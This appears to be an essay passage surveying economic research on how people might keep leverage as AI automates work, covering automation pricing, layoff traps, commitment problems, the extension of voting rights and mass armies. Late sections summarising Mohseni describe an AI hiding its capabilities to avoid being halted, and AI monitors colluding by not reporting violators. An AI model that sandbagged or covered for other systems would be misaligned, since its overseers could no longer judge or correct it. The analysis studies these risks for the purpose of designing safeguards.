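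People could try to keep the work by charging less. The machine pays for itself only if the price is above 70, so a united group of sellers might turn down higher bids and settle for 69. But this works only when there are few tasks. With 100 tasks, the price would have to stay below 25, and with a million it could hardly exceed the machine's running cost of 20. Developers can copy software at little cost and spread the expense of inventing it over a huge number of tasks, so charging less would protect a skill much better if few tasks required it.

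People can still benefit from a premium that brings about its own end. If the ten tasks recur every year and the machine takes three years to build, people earn 2,250 more over those three years than they would from a single buyer. When the work ends, they go back to alternatives worth 25 per task. They are worse off than under a single buyer only if those alternatives have disappeared, or if being needed had given them something besides pay.

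### When expensive labor encourages invention

The British economist John Hicks wrote in 1932 that a change in relative prices is "a spur to invention", and that inventors then try to use less of whatever has become expensive. Economists call this induced innovation. *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (Acemoglu, 2010) describes how historians have used the idea. H. J. Habakkuk argued that nineteenth-century American manufacturers mechanized faster than British ones because they were short of workers. Robert Allen argued that the spinning jenny spread quickly in eighteenth-century Britain, and slowly in France and India, because British wages were high enough to make it profitable.

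Expensive labor can also discourage invention. Acemoglu points out that when workers are scarce, fewer people can use a new machine, and that high wages reduce the profits of the companies that might buy it. He proves that a shortage of workers encourages advances in strongly labor-saving technology, where improvements lower the marginal value of labor, and discourages advances in strongly labor-complementary technology, where improvements raise that value.

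Two of Trammell's simple economies show the difference. Suppose there are 4 units of machines (AK), and the supply of labor (BL) falls from 12 units to 5.

| Output | Effect of better machines on wages | Gain from one more unit of machines when labor is 12 | Gain when labor is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| √(AK + BL) | Lower | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| (√AK + √BL)² | Higher | 2.6 | 2.1 |

Losing workers makes a better machine more valuable in the economy where machines lower wages, but less valuable in the one where they raise wages.

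Acemoglu finds that technology tends to be labor-saving in models where machines take over tasks from people. AI that does a translator's whole job fits that description, while AI that helps a web developer work faster may not. A general shortage of workers can therefore speed up invention in one industry and slow it in another.

The theorem is about a fall in the supply of labor. Acemoglu extends it to a wage imposed from outside, such as a minimum wage, provided employers hire fewer people when wages rise. A price that rises because more AI systems compete for human help is a different case, since the number of workers hasn't fallen and the number of tasks may have grown. Only one of the two reasons why expensive labor can discourage invention then applies, which is that a system that pays 100 for work worth 100 has no profit from that work to spend on research.

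### Which jobs companies automate first

Price also affects which available machines companies use. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) studied jobs that pay a rent, meaning more than the worker could earn elsewhere. The rent may come from bargaining, licensing rules, custom, or employers who pay extra so that workers try harder to keep their jobs.

Suppose a worker could earn 20 in most jobs but has one that pays 27, and a machine could do either kind of work for 24. The employer paying 27 buys the machine and saves 3, while an employer paying 20 keeps its worker. The replaced worker moves to a job that pays 20 and loses 7, which is more than the employer saves. Even if machines can do well-paid and badly paid work equally easily, companies will automate more of the well-paid work.

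Acemoglu and Restrepo found signs of this in American data from 1980 to 2016. Among workers of similar age, education and background, automation lowered wages most for those between the 70th and 95th percentiles of pay. This fits the theory, because workers at the bottom had no rents to lose and some at the very top did jobs that machines couldn't do. The groups most exposed to automation also moved out of jobs with signs of high rents, such as low quit rates. On average, the automated jobs had paid about 35 percent more than their workers could earn elsewhere.

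The loss of these rents explains about a fifth of the relative fall in the exposed groups' wages. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that cost savings from automation raised American productivity by 3 percent over the period, but that moving workers to less valuable jobs canceled 60 to 90 percent of the gain.

Pay that rival buyers have bid up is not a rent in this sense. If two AI systems both offer a worker 100, the worker's best alternative to either job is the other one, which pays the same. Acemoglu and Restrepo exclude high pay for specialized skills from their definition. Their estimates are good evidence that employers replace people whose pay is high relative to the cost of a machine, but they don't measure how quickly a premium created by competition would disappear. The estimates apply more directly to a union that holds the wage at 60 when its members would accept 20. A machine that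 costs 40 would replace those members, even though they would have worked for less.

### Automation that hurts the companies doing it

Companies could in principle hold back from automating if it would hurt them. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why rivals might automate anyway. Workers are also customers, and in the paper's model, a company that lays off a worker bears only part of the resulting loss in spending, because its rivals bear the rest.

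For example, if a job pays a worker 100 and an AI can do it for 40, a company saves 60 by replacing the worker. The worker used to spend 80 of the 100 on the industry's products and finds no other income. If every company makes the same choice, each saves 60 and loses 80 in sales for every job replaced.

| Companies in the industry | Sales that a company loses by its own layoff | Its gain from that layoff | Each company's gain if all do the same |
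|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | −20 | −20 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | −20 |
| 10 | 8 | 52 | −20 |

A company with no competitors keeps the worker. When two or more companies compete, each does better by automating regardless of what the others do, so they all automate and end up poorer. An agreement to stop automating wouldn't hold, because each company would gain by breaking it.

Lower wages make the problem smaller but don't remove it. If the wage fell to 50, automating a job would save 10 and destroy 40 in sales. With two companies, each would bear 20 of that loss and stop automating, but with ten, each would bear only 4 and carry on. The problem disappears once the wage falls almost to the cost of the AI, but by then the workers have little left to spend.

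Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a universal basic income doesn't change the companies' choice, because employed people receive it too and a layoff still costs the industry the same amount in sales. A tax on each automated task does, and in the example with two companies, a tax of 40 would make each company pay for the sales its layoff costs the other.

This result depends on how much of the lost spending comes back. In the basic model, the companies' owners buy none of the industry's products. If they bought some, or if laid-off workers found new jobs quickly, the companies would lose less. If workers moved to better-paid jobs, companies would automate too little rather than too much. An AI system that sells nothing to people would lose no sales by replacing them, so it would not have this reason to hold back.

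In the ten-task example, by contrast, a system that replaced people made them cheaper for its rival, so each waited for the other to do it. In the layoff model, a company that replaces people takes customers away from its rivals, so they all replace people too soon. Rivals are more likely to delay if they compete for scarce people, and more likely to rush if they sell mainly to the workers they are replacing. In the second case, more rivals could leave people's jobs less protected, even while rivalry raises the pay of those who still have one.

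### Promises from a party that is getting stronger

If the premium is temporary, people might use it to secure a lasting gain. They could ask AI systems to promise them a share of future output in return for helping the systems become independent. But the systems would have to keep that promise after they no longer needed people.

Suppose people and an AI produce 10 a year together, of which people get 6. If people let the AI become independent, output will rise to 100. Both sides would gain if the AI then gave people 20 and kept 80. But once it no longer needs them, it might give them only 5. People who expect this will stop the AI from becoming independent and keep their 6, although both sides could have had much more.

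Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon used it in 1995 to explain why states sometimes fight wars that leave both sides worse off. A state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms, so a declining rival may prefer to fight while it still has a chance.

Mohseni proves a two-period version for people and AI. After the first period, people can halt the transition and keep the terms they have. They do so if they expect worse terms in the second period, even when some other division would leave both sides better off. If the AI could bind itself in advance to a later share, people would never turn down a transition that could benefit both sides. Mohseni adds that the binding arrangement is itself the result of bargaining, so people will get better terms if they negotiate it before the AI's bargaining power grows.

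People might not notice that their time was running out. In another of Mohseni's results, people would halt any AI they knew was highly capable, so a highly capable AI does best by appearing weak. For instance, if continuing is worth 100 to the AI and a test has a 30 percent chance of exposing the deception, the AI will hide its abilities as long as hiding lowers its payoff by less than 70. An AI that cares about people may do the same, because it also loses if they halt it. The result assumes that highly capable systems are fairly rare. Mohseni concludes that people shouldn't decide whether to halt an AI based on its capability alone.

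Halting an AI is harder when several compete. In Mohseni's model there is only one AI, and halting it keeps the current terms in place. If several systems are moving toward independence, halting one may only let another take its place, so people would have to be able to stop them all to keep those terms.

One way around the problem is to ask for payment now. An AI that hands over 50 today can't later withhold it, as it could with a promised 5 a year. But it might take the 50 back, so even an early payment needs the kind of property protection that Hanson, Salib and Goldstein discuss.

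### Votes instead of promises

Another way to make gains last is to take a share of power instead of income. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that European elites gave poorer people the vote in the nineteenth century because the poor didn't believe promises of money.

In their model, the poor can threaten a revolution only in some years. Suppose a revolution would be worth 30 to them. The rich can pay them up to 5 a year, and the poor value each year's payment at 90 percent of the one before, so a payment that never stopped would be worth 50. But the rich will pay only in years when the poor are a threat. If q is the chance that any later year is such a year, a payment now and the expected later ones are worth

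5 + 45q.

If the poor are a threat four years in five, the payments are worth 41, so the poor accept them. If they are a threat only one year in five, the payments are worth 14, and they revolt unless they get something better. The vote is better because, as a majority, they can set taxes and collect 5 every year.

This implies that groups with a steady threat get money, while groups with a passing threat get political rights. Acemoglu and Robinson use it to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state without giving its workers real political power, while Britain and France extended the vote. If people's leverage over AI is temporary, the same reasoning suggests that they should ask for lasting power over decisions rather than higher payments. They would have to ask while their threat to withhold cooperation was still strong.

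The British evidence fits the argument about revolution fairly well. The prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament in 1831 that the aim of reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Riots came before the reform of 1867, which raised the number of voters from 1.4 million to 2.5 million.

Acemoglu and Robinson also discuss the theory that competing factions within the elite extended the vote to win support. Such competition is the closest parallel to several AI systems bidding for human cooperation. They accept that it probably contributed, but think the threat of revolution was the main reason poorer men got the vote in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden.

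In the model, nobody can take the vote away once it has been granted. But France gave all men the vote in 1848, took it from 2.8 million of them in 1850, and had a coup the next year. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that coups happen, but argue that people become harder to exclude once they have the vote and political parties have formed.

### When rival states needed soldiers

Wars between states more closely resemble competition over a human input. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, collected data on the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Before railroads, armies lived largely off the land, and an army of millions would soon have starved. Railroads could carry enough food and ammunition for armies that large, so governments started to need a large part of the male population. In wartime, each additional thousand kilometers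 of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers. France mobilized less than 3 percent of its people at the height of the Napoleonic Wars and more than 15 percent in the First World War.

Later technology reduced the need for soldiers. Countries that had acquired cruise missiles, which can hit a distant target precisely, mobilized a smaller share of their people. This evidence is weaker than that on railroads, and the pattern disappears when Onorato and colleagues leave out the two world wars. But overall, technology first made ordinary people more valuable to rival powers and then less valuable.

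The rivals conscripted soldiers rather than bidding for them in the ordinary sense, and a French farmer couldn't offer to serve Germany for better pay. But Scheve and Stasavage argue in *The Conscription of Wealth* that when governments conscripted ordinary men, voters demanded that the rich pay more of the cost of the war. They find that mass mobilization led to notably more progressive taxes. So people could gain from the rivalry by putting pressure on their own governments, even though they weren't free to change sides.

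Scheve and Stasavage also find that, without a war, neither universal suffrage nor left-wing governments regularly led to large tax increases on the rich. Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015) quotes research by Juliana Londoño Vélez with a similar result for wars in which more than 2 percent of the population served. These findings weaken the claim that the vote by itself was a commitment to redistribution. Acemoglu and Robinson note that British taxes rose from 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927, but the First World War falls within that period, so it is unclear how much of the increase was due to the vote.

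### After the need ends

Voting rights have survived the end of mass armies better than high taxes on the rich have. The United States taxed the highest incomes at 94 percent near the end of the Second World War and ended the draft in 1973. By 2026 the top federal rate was 37 percent, but Americans had kept the vote. Many other things affected tax policy in those decades, so the end of mass armies may explain only part of the fall. According to New Rambler Review's *Taxation as Compensation*, Scheve and Stasavage predict that taxes on the rich will rise again only if supporters find a fairness argument that works in peacetime.

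The survival of the vote is encouraging, but it's a weak test of what would happen if AI made people unnecessary. Governments that needed fewer soldiers still needed workers, taxpayers and officials. Anyone who wanted to take the vote away would also have needed police and soldiers willing to enforce the decision, even though they or their relatives would have lost the vote.

In Mohseni's summary, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human labor and thought, and that automation would end this dependence. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, also writing in 2025, share the worry that powerful institutions will do less for people they no longer rely on. Neither argument requires an AI with goals of its own. Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool, the danger comes from the people who control it.

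If a government collects 70% of its revenue from taxes on wages, a policy that ruins workers' health or drives them abroad is expensive for it. If automation reduces that share to 2%, the same policy costs it almost no revenue. Voters could still remove the government, but their protection would depend on the vote alone, because the government would no longer have a financial reason to look after them.

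Institutions often outlive their causes, including harmful ones. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its background paper for that year's economics prize, describes how harmful institutions, too, persist because of a commitment problem. Rulers who extract wealth from a population may refuse a reform that would make everyone richer, because they don't trust a promise to compensate them after they give up power. If a few owners of AI gained control before other people had secured lasting claims, the same problem could keep those people excluded.

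People can keep their rights after losing economic leverage if an AI would lose enough by violating them. In Mohseni's main illustration, a fully independent AI that doesn't care about people would leave them as well off as before AI only if it would lose more than a third of its full output in a breakdown. A loss that large is hard to maintain as a deterrent, because the same shutdown or legal penalty takes away a smaller fraction of an AI's output as the AI grows.

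Competition among AI systems also makes old promises harder to sustain, because the systems that honor them have less left to grow with. Mohseni models a population in which some AI variants leave people a share of resources and others leave them nothing. The variants that leave nothing spread unless their expected penalty is at least as large as the share they keep from people. Suppose the share is 0.2, and monitors catch half of the violators and take half of what they have. The expected penalty is 0.25, so the violators don't spread. If the monitors catch only 30 percent, the expected penalty falls to 0.15 and the violators spread.

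If the monitors are AI systems from the same population, violators wouldn't report one another, so detection would get worse as violators became more common. With the same figures, violators die out when they make up less than 20 percent of the population and take over when they make up more. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch. People could do this job as long as they can detect violations by systems more capable than they are.
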